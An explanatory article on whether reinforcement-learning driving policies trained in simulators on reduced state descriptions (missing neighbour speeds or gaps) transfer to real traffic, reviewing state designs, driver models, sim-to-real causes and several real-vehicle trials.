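# Do driving policies trained by reinforcement learning on simplified states transfer to real traffic?

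## What a driving policy observes and what a simplified state leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher over time. Researchers have used it to produce driving policies, which are learned rules that turn what a car observes into an action such as braking or changing lane. Much of this training takes place in traffic simulators, where the policy often receives only a list of numbers about the cars around it instead of camera images. Some lists give the speed and distance of every nearby car, while others leave out the speeds, the distances, or both. Whether a policy trained on such a list still drives well in real traffic is disputed, and the first point of dispute is what the list contains.

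### Learning by trial in a simulator

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to drive a 16.5 m truck and semi-trailer among eight passenger cars on a simulated three-lane highway. The vehicle a policy controls, here the truck, is called the ego vehicle, and the cars near enough to matter to its next action are its neighbours. Once a second, the policy received a *state*, a description of the situation in 27 numbers, and chose one of six *actions*: hold speed, accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s², brake at 9 m/s², or move one lane left or right. The simulator then moved every vehicle forward by a second and returned a *reward*, a single number. The policy earned up to 1 point for the distance covered, and lost 1 for a lane change and 10 for crashing, leaving the road, or coming within a car's length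 of another vehicle.

The learning algorithm does not chase the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step it lies in the future:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Hoel and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a crash 100 seconds away weighs about 37 percent as much as a crash now. Their algorithm, a deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action in a given state, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. At the start of training, all actions were random, and the random share fell to one in ten over half a million steps. The policy learned which actions were good only from the rewards, and could learn only about situations that the simulator produced.

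A policy that begins by acting at random is too dangerous to train on a public road. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* that a crash in simulation does almost no harm, and the policy still learns from it. Two simulators appear very often in this literature. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an established traffic simulator that moves each vehicle individually through a road network. Highway-env is a collection of small driving tasks; *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) used four of them, covering lane changes, merging, an intersection and a two-way road. Both simulators must track every vehicle's position and speed, but the designer chooses how much of that information the policy receives.

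### The true state and the observation

Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, give the policy a full state, which includes every neighbour's position and velocity. They simulate five vehicles at an intersection without traffic lights and describe each by two coordinates and two components of velocity, for a total of 20 numbers. The four other cars drive at constant speed, so the 20 numbers and the ego vehicle's chosen acceleration determine the next state exactly. This is the Markov property, which means the future depends only on the present state and action.

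Without the velocities, the property no longer holds. The ten remaining numbers are all positions, and they are the same for a car at rest and a car passing through the same spot at 10 m/s. After one step of Xie and Liu's simulator, a quarter of a second, the two cars are 2.5 m apart. A policy that receives only the positions cannot distinguish the two cases, a condition known as state aliasing. A list that leaves out some or all of the neighbours' speeds and distances is called a reduced state.

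The mathematical form for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, write it as a tuple of eight parts:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, T_0, \gamma, \Omega, \mathcal{O})$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of true traffic states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the reward function, $T_0$ the distribution of starting states and γ the discount factor. Partial observability is represented by Ω, the set of possible observations, and $\mathcal{O}(o \mid s)$, the probability that the policy receives observation $o$ when the true state is $s$. At each step, the policy receives an observation $o_t$ drawn from $\mathcal{O}(\cdot \mid s_t)$ and picks an action $a_t$ based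 only on $o_t$. The simulator then computes the next state and the reward from the true state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The policy can therefore lose ten points for a small gap that it never received as an input.

Even a full state leaves out what other drivers intend to do. Hoel and colleagues observe that no sensor measures this, so real driving is partially observed however good the sensors are. A common remedy is to give the policy its last few observations instead of only the latest one, since a car that has been drifting towards the lane marking is probably about to cross it. Hoel and colleagues found that a single observation was enough in their case. But the neighbouring cars in their highway simulation never left their lanes, so there was little intention to infer, and the 27 numbers already included each neighbour's relative speed.

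### From 26 numbers to a single flag

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives its policy one of the fuller lists of observations in recent use. The list covers six neighbours within 200 m: the vehicles ahead and behind, and those ahead and behind on either side. The policy gets the distance, direction, speed and heading of each, plus the ego vehicle's own speed and heading, for a total of 26 numbers. Some tasks add the distance to the destination or the state of the next traffic light. The list leaves out brake lights, turn signals and the car two ahead. If that car brakes hard, the policy's inputs don't reflect it until the car in between reacts.

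A state with a fixed number of slots for neighbouring cars suits dense traffic badly, because the number of cars that matter keeps changing. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a grid over three lanes, from 50 m behind the ego vehicle to 50 m ahead. Its four channels record whether each cell is occupied and the relative velocity, sideways displacement and relative heading of any vehicle in it. The grid comes to 1,212 numbers, and nine more describe the ego vehicle and its task. It works for any number of neighbours and drops very little about those inside its range, but it leaves out everything beyond 50 m. That range is generous in the paper's simulated jam, where drivers wanted to go 2 to 5 m/s, but at 30 m/s a car covers 50 m in 1.7 seconds.

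Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, use a more compact grid that combines position and speed in one layer. They divide three lanes into tiles a metre long, from 60 m behind the autonomous vehicle to 100 m ahead, for a total of 480 numbers. A tile under a vehicle holds that vehicle's speed, an empty tile holds 0, and a tile off the road holds −1. A stationary car therefore looks the same as empty road. This may do no harm under the assumption Makantasis and colleagues make, that vehicles on the highways they study do not stop suddenly, but real highways have stationary cars at the tail of a queue.

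Moghadam and Elkaim (2019), in *A Hierarchical Architecture for Sequential Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, leave speed out of the state. Their neural networks receive only the ego vehicle's lane and a grid that marks occupied cells with 1 and empty ones with 0. They also trained a policy that looks up each state in a table instead of using a neural network. A table needs an entry for every combination of inputs, so they reduced this policy's state to the ego lane and the distance to the nearest car in each lane, counted in cells from 0 to 8. With nine possible distances per lane, each additional lane multiplies the combinations by nine. Even so, most rows were still blank after 50,000 steps of training, because the policy had never met those situations. In evaluation, the table policy got past 99.14 percent of the cars it met, and the neural networks got past all of them over 100,000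 steps. The setting was DeepCars, a two-dimensional game that Moghadam and Elkaim wrote for the purpose. These results suggest that a policy can do without other cars' speeds in that game, but they are weak evidence about real roads.

*DRNet* (2023) also uses binary grids, but it stacks three of them from successive moments, so motion shows up as a change of cell. The policy isn't given speeds, but it can estimate them from these changes. The precision depends on the size of the cells and the time between grids. With cells 5 m long and grids one second apart, two cars whose speeds differ by 3 m/s can occupy the same cells in all three grids.

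Policies that control only speed and never change lanes can work with less information. In a simulation of part of Interstate 210 in California, Jang and colleagues gave each automated car three numbers: its own speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the bumper-to-bumper gap between them. With one car in ten automated, average fuel consumption across all vehicles fell by 25 percent. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three inputs and adds two gap thresholds, half a second of the automated car's speed history, and information about traffic further down the road. Neither set of inputs includes cars in the next lane, which matter mainly when one cuts in.

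The shortest description of a neighbouring vehicle is a single flag that is true if there is a vehicle ahead. The controller in the 2022 highway test with 100 cars received information about the traffic ahead in this form. The flag leaves out the leader's speed and the gap to it, so a truck 10 m ahead and a truck 60 m ahead both set it to true.

Designers accept these losses because simpler states speed up learning and require less sensing. Ye and colleagues report that some researchers feed the policy processed vehicle states instead of raw sensor data to reduce the number of trials it needs. Removing further inputs reduces that number again, provided the policy did not need them. Makantasis and colleagues have to assume cameras, lidar (a laser range sensor) and proximity sensors, software that fuses their readings, and accuracy to within centimetres. Speed is especially sensitive to measurement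 error, because they estimate a neighbour's speed from its position at two successive instants. If each position is off by 10 cm and the instants are a tenth of a second apart, the speed can be wrong by 2 m/s. The three numbers about the leader are much easier to obtain. For the Nashville highway data used in Jang and colleagues' simulator, one instrumented vehicle logged its own speed, the leader's relative speed and the gap.

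### Time to collision and the simulated driver

How urgent a situation is depends on both the gap and the closing speed, which is the ego vehicle's speed minus the leader's. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision, the time until contact if neither car changes speed. If an ego vehicle at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is 60 m behind a leader doing 20 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the leader is doing 25 m/s, the time to collision is 12 seconds. If the leader is also doing 30 m/s, the gap is not shrinking, so there is no time to collision. A policy that receives the gap without the leader's speed gets the same input in all three cases.

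Time to collision also misses some dangers because it is calculated as if the leader will not brake. Two cars driving 5 m apart at 30 m/s are in great danger, but their time to collision is undefined because the gap is not closing. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a time to collision for its controller, but its failsafe also keeps a gap of at least 30 m when both cars drive at 30 m/s. The ordinary definition would never trigger braking in that case.

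Gap and closing speed also govern the other cars in the simulator. Something has to move them, and that something is a driver model, a formula or a learned policy. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, tested against data from German freeways. It sets the acceleration of a car from its speed $v$, its gap $s$ and its closing speed $\Delta v$:

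$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the bracket describe acceleration on an empty road. A car at rest accelerates at its maximum rate $a$, and the acceleration falls to zero as the car nears its desired speed $v_0$. The exponent δ, normally 4, controls how late this decrease begins. The last term represents braking and compares the actual gap with a desired gap $s^*$, which consists of a minimum distance at standstill $s_0$, the distance the car covers in $T$ seconds, and a margin that grows with the closing speed. The parameter $b$ is the driver's comfortable deceleration.

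Jang and colleagues use $v_0$ = 35 m/s, $T$ = 1.24 s, $a$ = 1.3 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s² and $s_0$ = 2 m. With these values in the formula, the car from the example above, travelling at 30 m/s and 60 m behind its leader, holds its speed almost exactly if the leader is also travelling at 30 m/s. It brakes at about 2.1 m/s² if the leader is travelling at 25 m/s, and at about 5.7 m/s² if the leader is travelling at 20 m/s. The gap is the same in all three cases, so the difference in braking is due entirely to the closing speed.

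Treiber and colleagues designed the model to avoid crashes by using a squared brake term. A car approaching a stationary obstacle must brake at $b_k = v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time at a constant rate, but the formula makes it brake at approximately $b_k^2/b$. If the necessary braking exceeds the comfortable level $b$, the car brakes harder than it must, which brings the necessary braking down towards $b$. If the necessary braking is below $b$, the car brakes more gently than it must, and the necessary braking rises towards $b$. Collisions can still occur in a simulator because it advances in small time steps and mixes different vehicles, so Jang and colleagues add safety limits. They also choose parameters at which a small slowdown grows as it passes from car to car, and add random noise to the accelerations. Without such instability, the simulated traffic would lack the stop-and-go waves their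 controller was meant to smooth.

An Intelligent Driver Model car reacts without delay to the exact gap and closing speed. A policy with a reduced state shares the simulated road with cars that use the information it lacks.

### Four ways for the road to differ from the simulator

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and in the real world. For example, a policy that stopped safely behind every simulated queue might brake too late behind a real one. At least four separate faults could cause this, and fixing one would not fix the others.

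When a policy fails in real traffic, the most obvious possible cause is an input missing from its state. Without closing speed, for example, a policy cannot tell a moving queue from a stationary one, so it learns a compromise that suits the mix of the two in its training. Real roads may have more stationary queues, which would make that compromise a poorer fit. A better simulator might shift the compromise, but the policy would still need another input, or a memory of earlier ones, to distinguish the two cases.

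Even a policy that observes the full state can fail in real traffic if it was trained in unrealistic traffic. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained its policy on a circular three-lane road with up to 30 other cars, assuming that none of them would ever hit the car in front. Under those conditions, a policy can learn to cut in sharply because the car behind always brakes in time. In Xie and Liu's simulation, the other cars hold a constant speed whatever the ego vehicle does. Both policies had, or could have had, their neighbours' speeds as inputs, but extra inputs would not have taught either policy how a distracted human reacts.

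If the simulator models the ego vehicle's physics wrongly, the real car responds differently to the same throttle or brake command. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) studies this problem with a car-following task in which the vehicle's mass, air drag, engine output, engine response and tyre grip can vary. With the same engine force, a car that is 20 percent heavier accelerates about 17 percent less. On a wet road, the tyres may provide less braking than in simulation, even if the policy observes the traffic perfectly.

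Sensor and software faults corrupt inputs that the designer did include. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a reading that arrives half a second late overstates the gap by 5 m. Makantasis and colleagues partly accounted for this by testing their policy in SUMO with and without measurement errors. Delays can also be much longer. The commercial traffic feed that gave Jang and colleagues average speeds further down the highway ran about three minutes behind, and a car at 30 m/s travels 5.4 km in that time. If a simulator delivers such a feed without delay, it trains the policy on information about a jam that a real car would get only after driving into it.

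## The case that a small state helps a policy transfer

The best argument for a small state is based on two of these faults, wrong vehicle physics and corrupted sensor inputs. A simulator draws shadows and road surfaces imperfectly, and it calculates tyre forces from simplified formulas. A policy that receives camera images and controls the steering directly can come to depend on any of these details, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator. Engineers can instead convert the image into a short description of the road before it reaches the policy, and leave the tyres to a separate controller. The policy then has fewer simulated details to overfit, or learn as if they were true of driving in general. It should also need less training, since it doesn't have to learn what a road looks like. A person can also check a description of a road by looking at it, which is much harder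 with the internal numbers of a network that processes pixels.

### A truck that steered by a road mask

In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) moved a policy from simulation to a one-fifth-scale robotic truck without retraining it. They split the driving system into perception, policy and control modules. The perception module is a neural network that labels each pixel of a camera image as road or not road. The resulting mask removes texture, lighting and weather but keeps the shape of the road and the outline of anything that covers it.

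The policy receives the mask and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. It returns two waypoints, points for the truck to drive through. One is always 5 m away and the other 20 m, so the policy only has to choose two angles. The control module uses PID controllers to steer towards the nearer waypoint and adjust the throttle to hold a target speed. These controllers are feedback rules that respond to an error's size, accumulated total and rate of change. If another truck steers differently, engineers can retune the controllers and keep the policy.

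Müller and colleagues trained the policy in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. They used the imperfect road masks that their perception network produced from simulated images, although CARLA can supply perfect ones. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled photographs of real streets. On a scale where 100 means perfect overlap with the correct labels, it scored 92.2 on simulated images and 87.4 on real ones. A network trained on simulated images scored 97.5 on simulated images and 56.7 on real ones. With the Cityscapes network, the policy could get used to perception errors during training about as large as those it would meet outdoors.

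In simulation, waypoints helped the policy drive in a new town, and masks helped it handle new weather. A policy that went straight from images to steering and throttle finished about a quarter as many trips in a new town as in the training town, and none in new weather. When the policy chose waypoints instead, its success rate in the new town roughly doubled, but it still finished no trips in new weather. A policy that went straight from masks to steering and throttle handled new weather to some extent but drove weakly overall. The policy that used both masks and waypoints did best.

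The ranking was the same outdoors. Over 11 drives of 10 to 50 m, the best image-based policy finished 3, and the policy with masks and waypoints finished 9. A version with data augmentation, which adds random alterations to the training images, finished all 11. The sample is small, and a policy that fails 24 percent of the time would still finish 11 in a row about once in 20 attempts. On three longer routes, 2.8 km in total, the augmented version missed 4 of 23 turns at the first attempt and made all 4 at the second. It had ten minor mishaps, such as scraping the kerb, which it also once got stuck on and needed help.

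This is good evidence that an abstract description of the road can still work when a policy moves from simulation to reality, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in traffic. Müller and colleagues used imitation learning, in which the policy copies recorded driving. They recorded 28 hours of driving by a programmed expert, with no other vehicles or pedestrians on the road. A car ahead would appear in their mask only as a patch of non-road, and they list moving vehicles among the things the mask leaves out.

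### A policy that kept the camera image

Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, took the opposite approach with a full-size car. Their policy received a small colour image from a front camera, a copy of that image divided into road, road markings and everything else, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command. They trained ten variants in the CARLA simulator and tested them on nine real routes totalling about 2.5 km. In more than 400 drives at 15 to 30 km/h, they measured the share of the distance each variant covered without the safety driver taking over.

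Removing camera images should help a policy transfer if they mainly give it simulated details to overfit. Osiński and colleagues tried this in one variant, which received only the labelled version of the images, and it drove slightly worse than the baseline. The worst of the ten variants kept the images but trained with less visual variety. The others trained in ten kinds of weather, at two levels of graphics quality, and with noise, blur and changes of brightness added to the images. So designers have at least two ways to stop a policy relying on how a simulator looks. They can remove the appearance or vary it so much that it is no use as a cue.

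Müller and colleagues had also tried varied weather and heavy augmentation on their image-based policies, but these performed poorly outdoors. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle which method is better. Osiński and colleagues always supplied the labels along with the image, their training maps covered about half of the test routes, and they trained much longer, on roughly 100 million frames per policy. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) trained a policy with 32 inputs on about 4 million samples, and the policy then drove model vehicles 22 cm long without further training. The whole network has about 140,000 parameters and takes up less than half a megabyte. Driving small model cars is a much easier problem than driving a passenger car on a public road, so only part of the saving in samples comes from the smaller input.

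A more abstract state could have prevented one of the two failures on the full-size car. CARLA's standard maps had only double lines as road markings, and policies trained on them did not respond to single lines in real footage. A perception module that reported both as lane markings would have hidden the difference from the policy. The other failure came from the reward, so a smaller state would not have prevented it. On one bend, the policy earned points for following a reference route that cut across a kerb, and the real car drove over the kerb too.

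The policy was tested among real cars and pedestrians but trained in a simulation with no moving ones. It controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed constant, so it could not have braked for a slower car even if it had known that car's speed. The safety driver took over in every situation that looked risky. Osiński and colleagues also found that, among policies that drove decently, scores in simulation poorly predicted scores on the road.

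### How much the simulated vehicle matters

A small state does little to protect a policy from errors in the simulator's physics if the policy still controls the steering directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer an electric car along a given path. Each policy received 16 numbers, including the car's speed, its distance from the path, its heading error and its recent steering, and none of them described other vehicles. The policy chose how fast to turn the steering, and a separate controller handled acceleration.

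Voogd and colleagues kept the state the same and changed the simulated car. The simple version was a bicycle model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one and assumes that no wheel slips. The detailed version was a digital twin, a simulation built to match the test car. They also compared training on computer-generated paths alone with training that added paths recorded from the real car. The errors below are average distances from the path.

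| Simulated car and training paths | Error in simulation | Error on the real car |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detailed car, with recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |
| Simple car, with recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Detailed car, generated paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |

The policy trained on a simple bicycle model of the car had the smallest error in simulation, even though that test used a more detailed model. On the real car, it had a much larger error than the policy trained on the detailed model. Its average covers only three of the four test paths, but the comparison holds on those three, where the detailed-model policy averaged 34 cm. On one of them, however, the bicycle-model policy was slightly better, at 57 cm against 59 cm. Training on the detailed model without recorded paths also gave no better results than training on the bicycle model. Every 100,000 training steps took 11.7 hours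 with the detailed model, against 42 minutes with the bicycle model.

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, using three walking robots that navigated by camera. More realistic physics did not help their policies. It slowed the simulator, so the policies got less practice, and they also overfitted to errors in the simulated physics. Simple models of the robots' motion, based on real measurements, worked better. Voogd and colleagues note the contradiction. The difference in tasks may explain it. A navigation policy mainly has to decide where to go, whereas tyre slip and steering delay directly affect how accurately a policy steers a car.

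That suggests keeping the simple model but taking the steering away from the policy, which is what Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, did. They first trained a policy on a bicycle model to follow a path, and then trained a second network to predict the next four seconds of the first policy's driving. On the test track, a computer ran a virtual car according to these predictions. The real car followed the virtual car's course, using a standard steering controller for its sideways position and the following rule for its acceleration:

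$$a_R = a_V + 1.5\,(\sigma_V - \sigma_R) + 1.0\,(v_V - v_R)$$

Here $a$ is acceleration, $\sigma$ is distance along the path and $v$ is speed. The subscript $R$ stands for the real car and $V$ for the virtual one, whose position and speed come from one time step earlier. If the real car is 20 cm behind its target and 0.1 m/s too slow, the rule adds 0.4 m/s² to the virtual car's acceleration. If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for a step, and if the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

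Over 1.9 km of a closed test area, at speeds up to 11 m/s, the real car stayed within 2.9 cm of the virtual car's course on average. This error is about a twelfth of the digital twin's, but the two are not directly comparable. Voogd and colleagues measured the distance from the path the car was supposed to follow, while Steinecker and colleagues measured how closely the real car copied the virtual one. By the second measure, a real car that exactly copied a virtual car's poor driving would have zero error. Steinecker and colleagues did not analyse how well the policy itself drove, because they regard that as separate from the transfer.

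The policy received only the path, a target speed and the state of its own car. With this design, the real car runs 0.1 to 0.2 seconds behind the virtual one, or 3 to 6 m at 30 m/s. An empty track does not reveal the effect of this lag in traffic, where the gap to a braking car ahead would shrink by that distance.

### Varying the physics in training

Because the simulated physics will be wrong, designers can also vary it, a technique known as domain randomisation. Voogd and colleagues randomised the car's mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness. Designers hope that a policy that can drive many slightly different cars can also drive the real one.

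Domain randomisation has had mixed results. Osiński and colleagues varied the steering response, the delay, the target speed and the noise in the car's own measurements, but both policies trained this way drove poorly on the real car. They suspect that the variations did not match the differences that mattered on the road. Randomisation helped in the car-following task of *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, which had a safety-cost limit of 20. Under altered conditions, also simulated, a policy trained without randomisation had a cost of 30.98, and one trained with it had a cost of 21.58, still above the limit. In a second task, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal past hazards, randomisation raised the cost from 29.62 to 35.92, against a limit of 10.

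The same work proves that randomisation cannot fully replace a missing input. Suppose one action is better by $\Delta$ on a dry road, another is better by $\Delta$ on ice, and the policy's inputs do not distinguish the two surfaces. If the policy chooses the dry-road action with probability $p$, it loses at least $p\Delta$ on ice and at least $(1-p)\Delta$ on the dry road. One of these losses is at least $\Delta/2$, however long the training lasts. To avoid this loss, the policy needs information about the surface, such as a record of how the car responded to its last few commands.

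*TerraZero* (2026), which describes a fast simulator for training driving policies, reports that randomising the parameters of motion made policies more robust, but it lists tyre friction, suspension and air resistance as an open problem that randomisation alone does not solve.

### A full-size van with a bird's-eye view

In December 2025, a research team in Madison, Wisconsin, tested both kinds of abstraction on a Ford E-Transit van. The team had trained the policy by reinforcement learning entirely in the CARLA simulator. The policy's main input was a bird's-eye grid of a 20 m square around the vehicle. The grid had 14 layers, each marking where one type of object was, such as road, vehicles or pedestrians. The policy also received the next 15 points of its route and the van's speed, steering and throttle.

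This state is abstract but large. The grid has 192 by 192 cells in each layer, or about 516,000 yes-or-no values in total, compared with 27 numbers for the simulated truck of Hoel and colleagues. It still doesn't include the speeds of surrounding vehicles. An argument for making the input less realistic doesn't automatically support giving the policy less information about traffic.

The policy output a speed and a curvature, which is how sharply to turn. A formula then gave the angle of the front wheels, $\arctan(L\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature and $L$ the distance between the axles. For a bend with a radius of 20 m, the policy's command was the same for both vehicles, though the simulated car needed a wheel angle of about 8.2 degrees and the longer van needed 10.4 degrees.

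CARLA supplied a perfect grid for the first million steps of training. For the next half million, software built the grid from simulated camera images by labelling the pixels and projecting them onto flat ground. The van used the same software, so the policy had already been trained on the distortions the software would produce.

The team also derived a lower limit on the policy's real-world return. In simplified notation, with $J$ for the expected return, it is:

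$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{sim}} - C_1\varepsilon_{\text{seg}} - C_2\varepsilon_{\text{pid}} - \frac{C_3\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first loss depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{seg}}$, the average difference between the simulated and the real grid for the same scene. The second depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{pid}}$, the largest difference between the curvature the policy commands and the curvature the van follows. The last depends on $\delta$, the distance between the range of observations in the second stage of training and the range on the road. It runs from 0, when the ranges are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ reflect how sensitive the policy is to changes in the grid and how sensitive the reward is to changes in the vehicle's position.

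The formula is a useful list of things to improve, but its guarantee is weak. With the team's discount factor of 0.98, dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies the last loss by 2,500. $C_3$ is twice the largest possible reward for one step, so the loss comes to $5{,}000\,\delta$ times that reward. Two returns can differ by at most 100 times that reward, so the formula allows any outcome once $\delta$ reaches 0.02. Real and simulated camera views are unlikely to match closely enough to keep $\delta$ below that.

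$C_2$ grows with the square of the speed, because a curvature error pushes a fast vehicle off course much sooner. It is about 52 times as large at 108 km/h as at 15 km/h. The derivation also assumes that a small change in position changes the reward only slightly, which isn't true of a collision penalty, because the full penalty applies the moment two vehicles touch. None of the terms measures whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

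### Collisions in simulation and trials on the road

The team tested the policy in simulation among 20 cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians. It completed 57 percent of its routes with the perfect grid and direct control of the vehicle. That fell to 37 percent when the policy output curvature and speed instead, and to 27 percent when it also used the camera-based grid. In 30 test runs, this final version succeeded 8 times, collided 9 times and ran a red light 13 times.

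At the end of training, the policy crashed in 30% of runs with the final design, up only slightly from 27% with the original, because the runs had become much shorter. The average distance per run fell from 236 m to 86 m, and the number of collisions per kilometre rose from 9.7 to 22.4.

A likely cause is that the camera-based grid was inaccurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the true grid was 0.35 for the road and less than 0.01 for vehicles, so its vehicle layer did not put vehicles in the right places. The team could discover this because each layer has a meaning that a person can check, which is one of the advantages that supporters of abstraction claim. The result also shows that adding a variable to the state does not help much if the car's sensors cannot supply it accurately.

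On the road, the policy completed 18 of 20 trials behind a moving car, 16 of 20 with a static obstacle to avoid, and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. Some of the stop-sign trials included a pedestrian near the crossing. These rates are far higher than in simulation because the road tasks were far easier. The van dealt with one situation at a time, on two streets and on a single day. A safety layer, a separate controller that can override the policy, limited the van to 15 km/h and could trigger emergency braking.

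A second policy used the same input and output conversion but was trained with a simpler reward. It completed 14, 5 and 2 trials in the same three situations. At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 for the first policy. Since both policies used the same grid, abstraction alone cannot explain the first policy's success.

The low speed also made missing information less dangerous. The van mostly drove at 1 to 3 m/s. A vehicle braking at 3 m/s² needs 1.5 m to stop from 3 m/s, so a policy can wait until the gap is short and still stop in time. From 30 m/s, the same vehicle needs 150 m, which is far beyond the edge of the grid.

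The team also tested the policy in four simulated towns where it had not trained, and its success rate fell to between 0 and 10 percent. The version with the perfect grid did just as badly. Better cameras and controllers would not have prevented the drop, because the policy had learned to drive in only one town.

### What the policies knew about other cars

The experiments provide much less evidence about traffic than about cameras and steering.

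| Policy | Information about neighbours | Traffic in training | Traffic in the real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Outlines in a road mask | None | Scored turns and mishaps, not encounters |
| Osiński and colleagues | Camera image and labels | No moving vehicles | Real traffic, with safety driver |
| Voogd and colleagues | None | None | None, closed car park |
| Steinecker and colleagues | None | None | None, closed test area |
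| Ford van in Madison | Positions in a grid, no speeds | 80 moving road users | One situation at a time, up to 15 km/h |

None of these policies received a neighbour's speed as an input, and none received the gap as a number. This is weak evidence that policies can do without that information, because two of them drove with no other road users around and a third could not have braked for a slower car. The van comes closest to a real test, but it followed only one car, at little more than walking pace.

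A simplified state can leave out information without harming the policy if, for the task at hand, any two situations that look the same in it call for the same action. Leaving out the colour of the car ahead only compresses the scene, because a policy should brake the same way for a red car as for a blue one. The speeds of other cars are irrelevant on an empty road, but they matter behind a slower car, as the earlier example of the 60 m gap illustrates. Removing closing speed therefore causes state aliasing in the situations where braking matters.

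There is therefore a strong case for leaving textures, lighting and tyre forces out of the state. That case does not apply to the speed of the car ahead, which is a physical quantity with the same meaning in a simulator and on a motorway. The only transfer argument for leaving out this speed is that sensors may measure it badly, and designers can address this by training with realistic errors, as Müller and colleagues did with their road masks.

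*DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy whose input includes surrounding road users but not raw images. On the vehicle, an object detector supplies the road users, and other software supplies a local map and target points. The developers trained the policy by self-play, in which copies of a policy drive among one another, and mixed in flawed outputs from real onboard perception. They then installed it in a small fleet and had it drive on a crowded city road. Their evidence for that drive is a demonstration video, which is not enough to calculate how often the policy fails.

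## The case that missing speeds and distances are the fault

A policy that does not receive the speed of the car ahead must respond the same way to situations that need different responses. If this is the main reason such policies fail in real traffic, more training in the same simulator will not help, because the policy will still not receive that speed.

### Two cars that look the same

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, and all it receives about traffic is whether there is a car ahead within 80 m. In one case, that car is 70 m away and also doing 30 m/s. The gap is not shrinking, and the ego vehicle can keep its speed. In another case, the car is 30 m away and doing 15 m/s, so the closing speed is 15 m/s and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The ego vehicle must lose 15 m/s before it uses up the gap, which takes constant braking of

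$$b = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2s} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 30} = 3.75\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Any car can brake this firmly on a dry road, but this rate is enough only if braking starts at once. After half a second at constant speed, the gap is 22.5 m and the car must brake at 5 m/s². After a full second, the gap is 15 m and the car must brake at 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt.

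The input is "true" in both cases. A policy without memory acts only on its latest input, so it must do the same thing behind both cars. If it keeps its speed, it hits the slow car, but if it brakes at 3.75 m/s², it also brakes hard behind the other car, which poses no danger. Waiting for the next input does not help, because the input stays "true" behind the slow car until impact.

Adding the distance would let the policy distinguish these two cases but not others. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a truck at 30 m/s and could move into the left lane, where the nearest car is 60 m behind. If that car is also travelling at 30 m/s, the gap stays at 60 m, leaving room to move over. If it is travelling at 45 m/s, it closes the gap in 4 seconds, about as long as a lane change takes. Its driver can avoid a crash by braking at 1.9 m/s² immediately, or at 3.75 m/s² after two seconds of inattention.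 A policy that receives the distance without the speed will change lanes in both cases or in neither, and if it changes lanes in front of the faster car, it relies on the other driver to brake in time.

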